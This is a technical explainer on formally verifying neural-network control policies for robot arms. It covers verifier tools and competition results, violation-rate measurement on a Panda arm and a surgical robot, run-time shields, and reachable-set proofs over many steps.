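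The choice of which input to cut matters a lot. A simple rule is to cut the widest input. Li and colleagues often instead multiply each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, and cut the input with the largest product. In the example, the product is ⅓ × 0.5 ≈ 0.17 for x and 5/3 × 1 ≈ 1.67 for t, so the verifier cuts t. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

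Splitting the input region works best when the network has few inputs. Halving all 17 inputs of the reaching policy once produces 131,072 boxes, and halving them all again produces 17 billion. For networks with many inputs, verifiers can split on the ReLU units instead. They analyze two cases for an unstable unit, one where it is on (output equal to z) and one where it is off (output zero), which removes that unit's error in both.

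### Exact search

A verifier that splits on every unstable unit doesn't need to approximate. Each combination of on and off makes the network a linear function, and standard methods can find its exact minimum. The example has two combinations. When x ≥ t, the unstable unit is on, d = 2t, and the minimum is 0. When x ≤ t, it is off, d = x + t, and the minimum is 1. The exact lower bound is therefore 0.

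A *mixed-integer solver* searches these combinations by giving each unstable unit a switch s that is either 0 or 1. The following inequalities describe the unit's output y exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − s)

With s = 1 they force y = z, and with s = 0 they force y = 0. A *satisfiability solver* sets the switches one after another and backtracks when they contradict each other. NeuralSAT, a verifier of this type, also learns from each contradiction to avoid repeating it. Marabou, which Marzari and colleagues list under satisfiability and mixed-integer solving, extends Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks.

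The reaching policy has 128 ReLU units, each either active or inactive, so there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Over a smaller input region, many units are stable, meaning they stay active or stay inactive for every input. If the bounds show that 100 units are stable, at most about 268 million combinations remain, and a good solver rules out most of these in large groups.

The SAT ReLU benchmark shows why the exact problem is NP-hard. It translates instances of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output exactly when its conditions have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

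NP-hardness doesn't make every network hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances in the competition. For an arm policy, NP-hardness means that an engineer can't tell from the network's size how long a check will take. Retraining the same network can turn a check that took seconds into a timeout.

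Training can also make verification easier. Ladner and colleagues report results for two image classifiers with the same design, trained to withstand different amounts of change to the image. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of checks for the classifier trained on smaller changes and 1.32% for the one trained on larger changes, even though its checks covered larger regions. But the classifier trained on larger changes was also less accurate on ordinary images, at 57.74% compared with 85.37%. An engineer who trains an arm policy for easy verification should therefore test whether it still does its task well.

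### What current tools can handle

VNN-COMP runs all tools on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each check. Thirteen tools competed on 3,373 checks in the main track in 2026, and α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. The table compares it with three other well-known tools, using the competition results and the survey by Marzari and colleagues.

| Tool | Networks | Guarantee | Checks solved in 2026 | Examples of size handled |
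|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer | Sound; complete if it can split exhaustively | 3,164 | 18 of 18 checks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters |
| Marabou | Fully connected, convolutional | Sound and complete | Did not enter | No 2026 result |
| NNV | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, graph | Sound in its exact and over-approximate modes; another mode is only probabilistic | 1,991 | 96 of 100 checks on image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters |
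| nnenum | ReLU networks, mainly fully connected and convolutional | Designed to be sound and complete | 1,378 | 62 of 62 checks on networks with up to 262,000 parameters |

nnenum entered only about half of the benchmarks, which partly explains its low total. Marzari and colleagues list it as sound but not complete, while its developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks. NNV and nnenum both work with *star sets*, which describe a region by linear inequalities and can follow it through ReLU layers exactly, at the cost of many pieces.

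Verification tools have improved greatly on older problems. The best-known benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 186 checks on small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with about two minutes allowed for each.

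A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN found the 138-million-parameter classifier easier than two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, on which it solved 123 of 200 checks. Some of the checks on the large classifier changed only a single pixel, whereas the α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer benchmark and left out the checks that were easy to verify. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated flying robot and has a network of 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of its checks, proving 68, while NNV found nine counterexamples and proved nothing.

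The tool ACT did better on the transformers, scoring 200 out of 200. But this benchmark contains almost no violated properties, because they were filtered out. A faulty tool that returned "proved" every time would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

Verifiers are software and have bugs. The competition counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for NNV. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof can put an unsafe policy on a robot, and these totals don't separate the two. nnenum had no such errors in 2025, so error counts depend on the version as well as the tool. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, had no errors either, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Running two independent verifiers is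 a low-effort precaution for a safety case. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding is another source of error, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the robot's computer rounds every number. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a rule on one machine but not on another. An engineer can allow for this with a margin larger than the rounding error, for example by proving that a commanded angle stays below 1.979 radians when the limit is 1.98.

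Engineers can now call α,β-CROWN from MATLAB, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates. The tool also handles sines, cosines and multiplication, so an engineer can attach the arm's forward kinematics to the network's output and bound the position of the hand directly. nnenum can't do this because it is limited to ReLU networks.

### Which arm policies fit

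These tools work well on small, fully connected policies that receive joint angles and velocities. The networks closest in size to the reaching policy are two sentence classifiers, tested with a total of 1,080 checks. Each has 30 inputs and 128 ReLU units, the same number of units as the reaching policy, but in one layer instead of two. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 checks with a limit of 20 seconds each, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. Those checks used boxes around groups of similar sentences, but a joint-limit check in which 16 inputs cover their full ranges may be much harder, so an engineer should expect to divide it into many smaller checks.

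Recurrent policies, which keep a memory of earlier observations, are harder to bound because the memory is an extra input, and the verifier must determine which memory states can occur. Marzari and colleagues explain that standard methods include states that no real sequence of observations could produce, which leads to false alarms and loose bounds.

For policies that use cameras, a verifier can prove statements about small changes to a single image. One competition benchmark uses images of indoor scenes for robotics and tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 checks, but the images had 32 × 56 pixels and the movements were tiny, for example 0.01 mm. This is far from a proof for every view that an arm's camera could have of a table.

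Current tools handle diffusion policies badly for several reasons. The verifier has to bound the whole chain of refinement steps, and errors from each step feed into the next. The random starting numbers are also inputs, and a sixteen-command chunk uses 112 of them, far too many to split each one's range separately. These numbers usually come from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so no box contains every possible start. A box that extends four standard deviations in each direction misses about 0.7% of starts, because any of the 112 numbers could fall outside it. An engineer can close this gap by making the software redraw any number outside the box, but this doesn't reduce the number of inputs or the errors that build up across steps.

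Large vision-language-action models are even further beyond what current verifiers can handle. They often have billions of parameters, and they use *attention*, which multiplies computed values together, so they lack the piecewise-linear structure of ReLU networks. The competition's vision transformers are much smaller. They have two or three layers, take images of 32 × 32 pixels, and use simplified normalisation that makes them easier to verify. Even for these, the checks covered only changes of 1/255 in the brightness of each pixel.

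### Probabilistic bounds

When a proof is out of reach, an engineer can settle for a statement about probability. The simplest method is to draw random inputs from the region and run the policy on each. If n independent samples all obey the rule, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability of a violation is at most about

ln(1/δ)/n

For example, 10,000 samples without a violation give 99.9% confidence that the probability of a violation is below 0.07%. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, and it works equally well for a diffusion policy or a vision-language-action model, as long as someone can run the policy enough times.

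Other methods extract more information from each sample. PT-LiRPA combines sampling with linear relaxation to bound the probability of an unsafe action. *Conformal prediction*, which NNV offers for large networks, calculates from a set of sample outputs a range that will contain a new output with a chosen probability. Related methods, such as the ProVe family, estimate the violation rate. In one test reported by Marzari and colleagues, a sound method took 656 seconds to map 78.7% of a policy's unsafe inputs, while a probabilistic one mapped 90.08% in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%.

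A range taken directly from samples is never too wide, but it is too narrow if the samples miss the extremes. In one test by Corsi and colleagues, the true range was 0.0091 wide, but 20 samples gave a range 0.0063 wide. An engineer who treats such a range as a proof could approve an unsafe policy. SobolBox, a competition tool that relies on sampling and optimisation, answered all 21 checks on a set of image-generating networks but got two wrong.

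A probabilistic bound also depends on how the engineer draws the samples. If the samples are spread evenly over the region but the arm spends most of its time near one joint limit, the real frequency of violations could be much higher than the bound. Even a correct bound can be too weak for a robot that makes many decisions. At ten decisions a second, a bound of 0.07% per decision would allow about 25 violations an hour.

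## Joint-limit and workspace checks on two trained controllers

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at the University of Verona and their collaborators checked two trained manipulation policies against joint and workspace limits. One policy turned the joints of a Panda, a seven-joint arm from the maker of the FR3, and the other moved a simulated surgical instrument. Both chose from a short list of moves. The researchers measured how much of the input region led a policy to break each rule, instead of stopping at the first counterexample.

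### Twelve rules for the Panda arm

The Panda policy had to turn the joints in small steps until the hand reached a target. Corsi and colleagues first checked the policy in 2020. A year later, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli repeated the check with a more rigorous method in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The network had nine inputs, the angles of six joints and the three coordinates of the target, each scaled to between 0 and 1. In the 2020 version, it had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, like the small reaching policy. Each of its twelve outputs was the score for turning one of the six joints 2 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise. At every step, the arm made the move with the highest score.

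Each joint had two rules, one for each end of its range. When the joint is at the end of its range, the policy must not choose to turn it further, whatever the other joints and the target are doing. For the first joint, with angle x₀ and outward move 0, the rule is:

if x₀ = 1 and x₁, …, x₈ are anywhere between 0 and 1, then y₀ < yᵢ for at least one other move i

This is an *action-ranking property*, which constrains the order of the scores, not their size. The outward move may have a high score, as long as some other move scores higher. The highest-scoring move can also change with the input, for example from turning joint 3 for one target to turning joint 5 for another. The scores' ranges over the whole region therefore usually overlap.

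### How ProVe measures violations

The 2021 paper introduced ProVe, short for "Property Verifier", to deal with this overlap. For each box of inputs, it does the following:

1. It computes a range for every score by interval propagation.
2. If some other move's lowest possible score is above the outward move's highest, the policy can't choose the outward move anywhere in the box. ProVe marks the box as safe.
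3. If the outward move's lowest possible score is above every other move's highest, the policy chooses it everywhere in the box. ProVe marks the box as a violation.
4. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and checks both halves.

The *violation rate* is the total volume of the violating boxes divided by the volume of the whole region. The *safe rate* is the same ratio for the safe boxes.

Suppose only one target coordinate t varies, from 0 to 1. The outward move scores t, and the best other move always scores 0.7. Over the whole region the outward score ranges from 0 to 1, which falls on both sides of 0.7, so ProVe cuts the region at 0.5. The lower half is safe, but the upper half is undecided. ProVe cuts the upper half at 0.75 and finds that everything from 0.75 to 1 is a violation. It then cuts the remaining piece at 0.625 and finds that the part from 0.5 to 0.625 is safe. ProVe has marked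 62.5% of the region as safe and 25% as violating, with 12.5% undecided, so the violation rate is between 25% and 37.5%. The true value is 30%. An ordinary verifier would have returned one counterexample, such as t = 0.9, and stopped.

The cutting could go on forever around t = 0.7, so ProVe stops at a chosen precision, which for the arm was the 2-degree step. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Corsi (2023), proves that ProVe always finishes and that its pieces cover every value on such a grid. But the pieces can leave gaps between grid values, so a policy with a reported violation rate of zero could still break a rule at an angle that isn't on the grid. An engineer can close these gaps by rounding every observation to the grid before the network receives it.

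Like other methods that split the inputs, ProVe can need exponentially more boxes as the number of inputs grows, so it is practical only when it can settle most of the region in large boxes. On the 15 standard properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 for Neurify, although Neurify was faster on four of the easier properties.

The 2020 check used sampled ranges, so its results for the arm were not proofs. The 2021 paper uses "SAT" to mean that a property holds, the opposite of the VNN-LIB convention.

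### Safety fell while success stayed high

Corsi and colleagues trained the arm policy several times from different random starts and tracked its safe rate alongside its success rate. Early in training the safe rate was high, even though the arm could not yet do its task. They explain that an untrained policy tends to stay still or move near its starting position.

Part of this early safety comes from the way the rules are written. A policy that ignores its inputs and always chooses the same move breaks one of the twelve rules everywhere and never breaks the other eleven. Its mean violation rate is therefore one twelfth, or 8.3%, which gives a safe rate of about 92% without any learning.

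As the policy learned the task, its safe rate began to rise and fall with its success rate. Late in training, success stayed high but the safe rate became unstable and dropped overall. Networks that reached the target equally often had very different safe rates. Corsi and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward, which favours shorter paths and so encourages riskier moves. They saw the same pattern in a wheeled robot, which began to pass closer to obstacles after it had apparently mastered its task.

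An engineer who keeps the final network, or the one with the highest reward, could therefore pick an unsafe one. It is better to save many versions during training, verify those that succeed often enough, and choose the one with the lowest violation rate.

There is some evidence that this ranking is meaningful. For aircraft networks, the 2021 paper compared how often networks violated two simple rules against turning towards a nearby intruder with their estimated collision rates in a public set of dangerous situations. Networks with violation rates of about 50%, 20% and 5% had collision rates of 14.21%, 5.04% and 0.72%. But a network that satisfied all 15 standard properties still had a collision rate of 0.56%, because those properties don't cover every way to collide.

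### Looking up unsafe inputs while the arm runs

ProVe also lists the violating boxes. Corsi and colleagues proposed that the software search this list for the current input before each move, so that it could prevent a violation.

The search has to be fast enough not to delay the arm. The researchers calculated that a 2-degree step takes about 0.01 seconds, based on the Panda's data sheet. At the low violation rates of their trained policies, a complete search always took less time than that. At a violation rate of about 12%, it took about 1.02 seconds, roughly a hundred times too long. That violation rate is also worse than that of the policy that ignores its inputs.

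For a joint limit, though, the software doesn't need the list, because it already has the joint's angle and the move the network has just chosen. If the joint is at its limit and the move would turn it further, the software can block that move and take the next-best one. This takes a few comparisons, whatever the violation rate. The list is more useful before deployment, when it shows where the policy would need correcting and how large those regions are.

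### A surgical instrument in simulation

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) applied the same kind of check to a workspace. In a simulated operation to remove part of a kidney, the policy had to grasp the fatty tissue covering the kidney and lift it to expose a tumour, a step called tissue retraction.

The policy controlled the tip of an instrument on a da Vinci surgical robot. Its inputs were whether the gripper was open or closed, the tip's position, the position of its current goal, and the distance between the two. At each step it could move the tip 0.5 mm forwards or backwards along each axis, or leave it where it was. The policy did not receive the arm's joint angles, so the check covered the tip's workspace but not the joints.

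Pore and colleagues trained one policy with a penalty whenever the tip left a cylindrical workspace or the arm touched an organ, and another without the penalty. They then wrote eleven properties, one for each side of the workspace during the approach and the retraction. They left out one side during the approach because it had no obstacles.

| Limit | Violation rate with penalty | Violation rate without penalty |
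|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach, upper x | 0% | 7.6% |
| Approach, lower z | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Approach, upper z | 0% | 29.8% |
| Retraction, lower x | 0% | 11.3% |
| Retraction, upper x | 0% | 20.7% |
| Retraction, lower y | 0% | 75.0% |
| Each of the other four | 0% | 0% |
| **Mean of all eleven** | **3.07%** | **27.02%** |

The penalty barely affected task performance. Pore and colleagues started the instrument from 25 positions and measured how much of the tumour was visible on camera afterwards. The average was 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

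Despite the low mean, the penalised policy broke the lower x limit in 24.4% of the input region, and the spinal column lies on that side. A mean gives this limit the same weight as one with only soft tissue behind it. Pore and colleagues suggest weighting the properties by the harm a violation could cause.

They think the lower x limit was hard to learn because the spine is a complex obstacle. But another of their policies, trained with penalties for only three limits including this one, had a violation rate of zero on it, so the limit was learnable. That policy broke the upper z limit during the approach in 100% of the region. Training with all the penalties may have reduced safety on the lower x limit in exchange for satisfying the other limits.

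Training with a penalty doesn't guarantee that the policy will obey the rule. Pore and colleagues write that the policies trained on only some of the limits had no violations of those limits, but their table lists rates of 14.3% and 1.6% for two of them. About halfway through training, the fully penalised policy had a mean violation rate of 39.31%, higher than that of the finished policy trained without a penalty.

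These properties also cover only the top-ranked move. Pore and colleagues note that the policy selects its moves with some randomness. If it still does so after deployment, the robot could take an outward step that ranks second. The check applies only if the software always chooses the top-ranked move.

### Why the violation rate is not a probability

The violation rate doesn't measure the true probability of a violation, because some states occur more often than others, as Corsi and colleagues wrote in 2020. Both 2021 papers incorrectly describe the rate as an upper bound on the probability of failure.

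Suppose a joint is at its limit, and the policy turns it further only when the target lies in the outermost 5% of the table. If no other input affects this, the violation rate is 5%, however the targets are distributed. The policy breaks the rule for 5% of targets if they are spread evenly over the table, for 60% if a conveyor belt delivers 60% of the parts to that outer strip, and for none if no parts arrive there.

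An engineer can use the violation rate to bound the probability of a violation by limiting how uneven the inputs are. If no part of the region is more than k times as likely as it would be under an even spread, that probability is at most k times the violation rate. For the conveyor belt, k is 12, so the bound is 12 × 5% = 60%. A proof that no input in the region breaks the rule needs no such assumption, because it holds for every distribution of inputs.

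The probability also depends on how often the arm enters the region. Pore and colleagues ran their penalised policy for 1,000 episodes and found that it rarely reached the violating states.

Some of the violating inputs in the surgical study may be impossible. The distance to the goal follows from the positions of the tip and the goal, but the network receives it as a separate input. A box lets these inputs vary independently, so it includes cases in which the tip is at its goal but the stated distance is large. Violations in these cases raise the violation rate but can't happen in practice unless a sensor or the software fails. Leaving the distance out of the network's inputs would remove the problem.

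### From one decision to a safe motion

Even if the Panda policy had satisfied all twelve rules everywhere, it could still have driven a joint past its limit. The formula in the 2020 paper covers only x₀ = 1, the exact end of the range. When a joint is 1 degree from the end, the rule doesn't apply, and a 2-degree step takes the joint 1 degree past its limit.

This can happen even if every step is exact. Joint 1 of the FR3 has a range of about 332.4 degrees. Starting from its lower limit, 166 steps of 2 degrees bring it to 0.4 degrees below its upper limit, and the next step takes it 1.6 degrees past. To prevent this, the rule has to cover the last 2 degrees before the limit, or x₀ from about 0.994 to 1 on the scale from 0 to 1, plus a margin for tracking error.

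The wider rule is sufficient only if the joint comes to rest after every step. Without a pause between steps, the joint also needs room to brake, about 20 degrees for joint 1 of the FR3 at top speed. The Panda network's inputs don't include joint speeds, so its output can't depend on whether a joint is at rest or moving fast. An engineer would have to make the arm stop after each step or forbid outward moves over a much larger part of the range.

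The surgical policy could overshoot in the same way if its properties applied only at the boundary. A 0.5 mm outward step from 0.2 mm inside the boundary would put the tip 0.3 mm outside. The properties also set limits along straight axes, but the training workspace was a cylinder, so the two can't match exactly. They constrain only the tip, although the rest of the instrument could also touch an organ.

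In the thesis, Corsi points out that whoever writes a one-step property must already know which decisions will cause trouble later. To address this, Corsi links several copies of the network so that the state after one decision becomes the input for the next. A verifier then searches for any sequence of decisions that ends in an unsafe state. This requires a linear model or linear over-approximation of the robot's motion, and it gives only a yes-or-no answer, without a violation rate.

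### Counting and listing unsafe inputs

In later work from the same group, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studied how to compute violation rates exactly. Its method uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any unsafe input, and whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and checks each half. The paper proved that the problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took between three and four hours. With five inputs, compared with the Panda policy's nine, it had not finished after 24 hours.

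They therefore developed an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples unsafe inputs and splits the region so that about half of them fall on each side. It keeps one side at random and repeats the process until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly, then scales that count up to the whole region. Any single run can be far off, so CountingProVe takes the lowest result from 350 runs, which is a lower bound on the violation rate with more than 99% confidence. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound. For a network with ten inputs, the method placed the rate between 74.25% and 77.23% in five hours.

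An engineer who wants to repair a policy also needs to know where the unsafe inputs are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ε-ProVe, which lists the safe boxes. It replaces interval propagation with sampling, and accepts a box if all the sampled inputs obey the rule. For example, 1,380 samples without a violation give 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is safe. The remaining 0.5% could be unsafe, so this guarantee is weaker than a proof by interval propagation.

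### Using violations during training

Pore and colleagues penalised their policy only after something had gone wrong. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, also penalised what a policy would do in similar situations. After a collision, they sample inputs from a small region around the state where it happened, run the network on each, and count how often it chooses the move that caused the collision. If it does so for 30 of 100 samples, the estimated violation rate is 0.3. They subtract a penalty based on this rate from the reward, so the policy can learn that the whole region is dangerous without further collisions.

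In their tests, policies trained this way visited fewer unsafe states than policies trained with ordinary collision costs. Formal verification after training also found lower violation rates. In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2026) extended the approach with probabilistic guarantees on the sampled estimate and tested it on standard benchmarks and real navigation robots. Those guarantees cover only the accuracy of the penalty, so the finished policy can still be unsafe and an engineer has to verify it after training.

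### Shields that switch on only where needed

A shield that checks every command can use a lot of computing time, especially if it has to solve a difficult problem to find a safe alternative. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduced this time with *verification-guided shielding*. They first verify the policy and divide its input region into parts proved safe and parts that are not. While the robot runs, the shield is active only in the unproved parts.

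The run-time lookup for the Panda became too slow when its list of boxes grew long. Verification-guided shielding has the same problem, with about 60,000 unsafe regions in one case, so it groups the regions into clusters that the software can search quickly. If a cluster also encloses some safe inputs, the shield runs more often than necessary, but this doesn't make the robot less safe.

Trial runs alone are not enough to decide where a shield is needed. In the tests, one policy had no collisions in 100 trials, yet verification found unsafe inputs. For a robot navigating without a map, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal step and relied on probabilistic verification, so the regions without a shield were only probably safe.

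Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, used a list of unsafe regions to build a filter that corrects a policy's commands. In simulations of a small robotic boat, the filter reduced collisions from 11.22% to zero and raised the share of runs in which the boat reached its goal from 84.2% to 87.0%. The list came from sampling, so these results don't prove that the filter prevents every collision.

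## Proving safety over many steps with reachable sets

The one-step checks on the Panda policy could not rule out an overshoot because they covered each decision but not the motion that follows it. A closed-loop proof includes that motion. It begins with every possible initial state of the arm and computes, one decision at a time, every state the arm could be in next. The arm is safe for as long as these *reachable sets* contain no forbidden states.

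### The loop

Let X₀ be the set of starting states, each of which lists the arm's joint angles and usually its joint speeds. Let π be the policy and f the model of the arm, which gives the next state from the current state x, the command and a disturbance w. The disturbance can be anything in a bounded set W, which covers effects such as friction that the model leaves out. The verifier repeats three operations:

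1. It bounds the policy's commands over the current set Xₖ, using the methods for bounding a network's output.
2. It pushes the states and commands through the arm's equations of motion, with every permitted disturbance, to get Xₖ₊₁.
3. It compares Xₖ₊₁ with the limits, and continues if the two don't conflict.

As a formula,

Xₖ₊₁ ⊇ { f(x, π(x), w) : x in Xₖ, w in W }

where ⊇ means "contains". If Xₖ contains every state the arm could be in after k decisions, then Xₖ₊₁ contains every state it could be in after k + 1. Since X₀ contains every permitted start, no motion can escape the sets.

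These sets are over-approximations, so a set that crosses a limit doesn't prove a violation, and tools search for real violations separately. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If a run breaks a limit, CORA recomputes it with sets, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

### How false alarms arise

Take a single joint with an upper limit of 2.90 radians. Its policy steers towards 2.5 radians by commanding a velocity of 2(2.5 − q), and it decides every 0.1 seconds. If the joint follows the command exactly, its next angle is

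q′ = q + 0.1 · 2(2.5 − q) = 0.8q + 0.5

The joint starts between 2.0 and 2.4. It can never pass 2.5, because each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap.

Now suppose the verifier bounds the command and the angle separately. Over the starting range, the command lies between 0.2 and 1.0 radians per second, so the joint moves between 0.02 and 0.10 radians. Adding the largest movement to the largest angle gives an upper bound of 2.50 radians. This bound combines the angle of one state with the command of another, because the policy commands 1.0 only when the joint is at 2.0 radians and commands 0.2 when it is at 2.4.

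| Step | Angle and command bounded separately | Exact set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 to 2.40 | 2.00 to 2.40 |
| 1 | 2.02 to 2.50 | 2.10 to 2.42 |
| 2 | 2.02 to 2.60 | 2.18 to 2.436 |
| 3 | 2.00 to 2.69 | 2.244 to 2.449 |
| 4 | 1.96 to 2.79 | 2.295 to 2.459 |
| 5 | 1.90 to 2.899 | 2.336 to 2.467 |
| 6 | 1.82 to 3.02 | 2.369 to 2.474 |

The exact reachable set shrinks by a fifth at every step, but the computed set grows by a fifth. At step 6 the computed set passes the joint limit, and the verifier reports a violation that cannot happen.

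Splitting the starting range helps less over many steps than it does for a single decision. Splitting it into four pieces delays the false alarm from step 6 to step 12. Since the error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, a proof for one joint over 100 steps, or ten seconds of motion, would require about 41 million pieces.

### Set shapes

The bounds in the example come from boxes, which take little computation but don't represent how the variables depend on each other. If an angle and a speed always rise together, the possible states lie along a diagonal line, but the smallest box around that line also includes impossible states with a high angle and a low speed.

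A *zonotope* stores a centre plus a list of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The starting range becomes q = 2.2 + 0.2e, with e between −1 and 1. The policy's command is then 0.6 − 0.4e, and the next angle is

2.2 + 0.2e + 0.1(0.6 − 0.4e) = 2.26 + 0.16e

This is exactly the range from 2.10 to 2.42. The false alarm disappears because the same e appears in the angle and the command, so the two e terms partly cancel.

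A real policy isn't linear, so its linear bounds have some error. If they are off by up to 0.1 radians per second, each step adds up to 0.01 radians of error but also shrinks the existing errors by a fifth. The errors therefore never total more than 0.05 radians, and the computed angle stays below 2.55 radians for any number of steps. Each step also adds a new unknown to the list, so tools occasionally merge old ones and lose some precision.

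Arm dynamics are also nonlinear, because gravity's effect and the positions of the links depend on sines and cosines of the joint angles. A *Taylor model* approximates these functions with a polynomial and adds an interval that contains the error. For an angle θ between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, replacing sin θ with θ causes an error of up to 0.021. With θ − θ³/6, the error is below 0.0003. Higher-order polynomials give tighter bounds, but the number of terms grows very quickly with the number of joints.

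Most current tools combine several shapes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the unknowns. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the physical system and zonotopes for the network. Converting between shapes can itself cause false alarms. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) points out that earlier tools often turned a Taylor model into a box before passing it to the network, which discards the dependence that the Taylor model recorded. The paper's tool, DiffReach, keeps the linear part throughout.

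Reachable sets can be computed exactly when the network is piecewise linear and the physical model is linear, but the number of sets can grow with each step. In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues computed exact star sets for the networks steering an underwater vehicle. Because each step produced several sets, they enclosed them all in one larger set before continuing, so the result was no longer exact. In three scenarios they proved that the vehicle stayed at least 2 m from the obstacle's centre for up to 30 seconds. In the fourth, the computed set overlapped the forbidden zone at step 11, so the result was inconclusive. Each state in the starting sets could vary by only 0.0001 either way.

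### Motion between decisions

A proof that checks the arm only when the controller makes a decision doesn't cover the motion between decisions. This doesn't matter for a joint that moves at constant velocity between decisions, because its highest angle occurs at one end of the interval. But a joint driven by torque can swing past a limit and return before the next decision.

To cover the whole interval, tools guess a range for the motion and then check it. Suppose friction slows a joint according to v′ = −2v, where v is the joint's speed and v′ is the rate at which it changes, and the joint starts at 1 radian per second. The tool guesses that the speed stays between 0.7 and 1.0 over the next 0.1 seconds. Then v′ lies between −2.0 and −1.4, so the speed drops by at most 0.2 and stays between 0.8 and 1.0, which is inside the guessed range and confirms the guess. Repeating the calculation with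 this tighter range puts the speed at the end of the interval between 0.80 and 0.84. The true value is 0.819. A guess of 0.9 to 1.0 would have failed the check, and the tool would have widened it.

The proof also has to match the controller's timing, because a proof for one decision rate doesn't carry over to another. Most policies compute a command and hold it until the next decision. The tool immrax can't model this and assumes the network updates its command continuously. On a single-pendulum benchmark, three other tools proved the network met its specification with commands held for 0.05 seconds. The same network failed the specification under immrax's assumption.

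### Results on arm-like systems

The arm example with the longest history involves a network that predicts an arm's position but doesn't control the arm. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) trained a network to predict the position of a two-joint arm's hand from its joint angles. The network had only five hidden units, according to *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (2020). They divided the range of joint angles into small cells, bounded the predicted position over each cell and checked that it stayed inside a safe region.

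Later work used the example to test splitting methods that need fewer cells. The original uniform grid had 729 cells. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) split only where the bounds crossed the safe region, and needed 15 cells and 0.27 seconds. For the related task of estimating the whole output set, *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) reduced the number of cells from 16,384 to 397 and the time from 4.4 seconds to 0.14.

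None of this proves anything about a policy, because the network doesn't control the arm's motion and there is no control loop. It also doesn't fully prove that the real hand stays in the safe region. The training data came only from the arm's normal working zone, with both joints between 75 and 105 degrees, but the safety check covered 60 to 120 degrees. Outside the training range the network was extrapolating, so it could predict a position inside the safe region while the real hand was outside. Engineers know an arm's forward kinematics exactly, so they can bound that formula instead of the network.

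The double pendulum is a better test because it is a two-joint arm, moving in a vertical plane, with a neural network setting both motor torques. It is one of twelve benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for closed-loop verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Both angles start between 1.0 and 1.3 radians from upright, and both speeds start between 1.0 and 1.3 radians per second. One controller has to keep all four values between −1.7 and 2 for one second, and another has to keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Each proof covers 20 decisions. The table also includes a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, the largest physical system that any of the tools proved safe.

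| Tool | Double pendulum, 1 s | Double pendulum, 0.4 s | Quadrotor, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Undecided (5.6 s) | Violation (5.6 s) | Proved (33 s) |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved (67 s) | Violation (1.2 s) | Proved (3,466 s) |
| JuliaReach | Proved (825 s) | Violation (0.4 s) | Undecided (9.5 s) |

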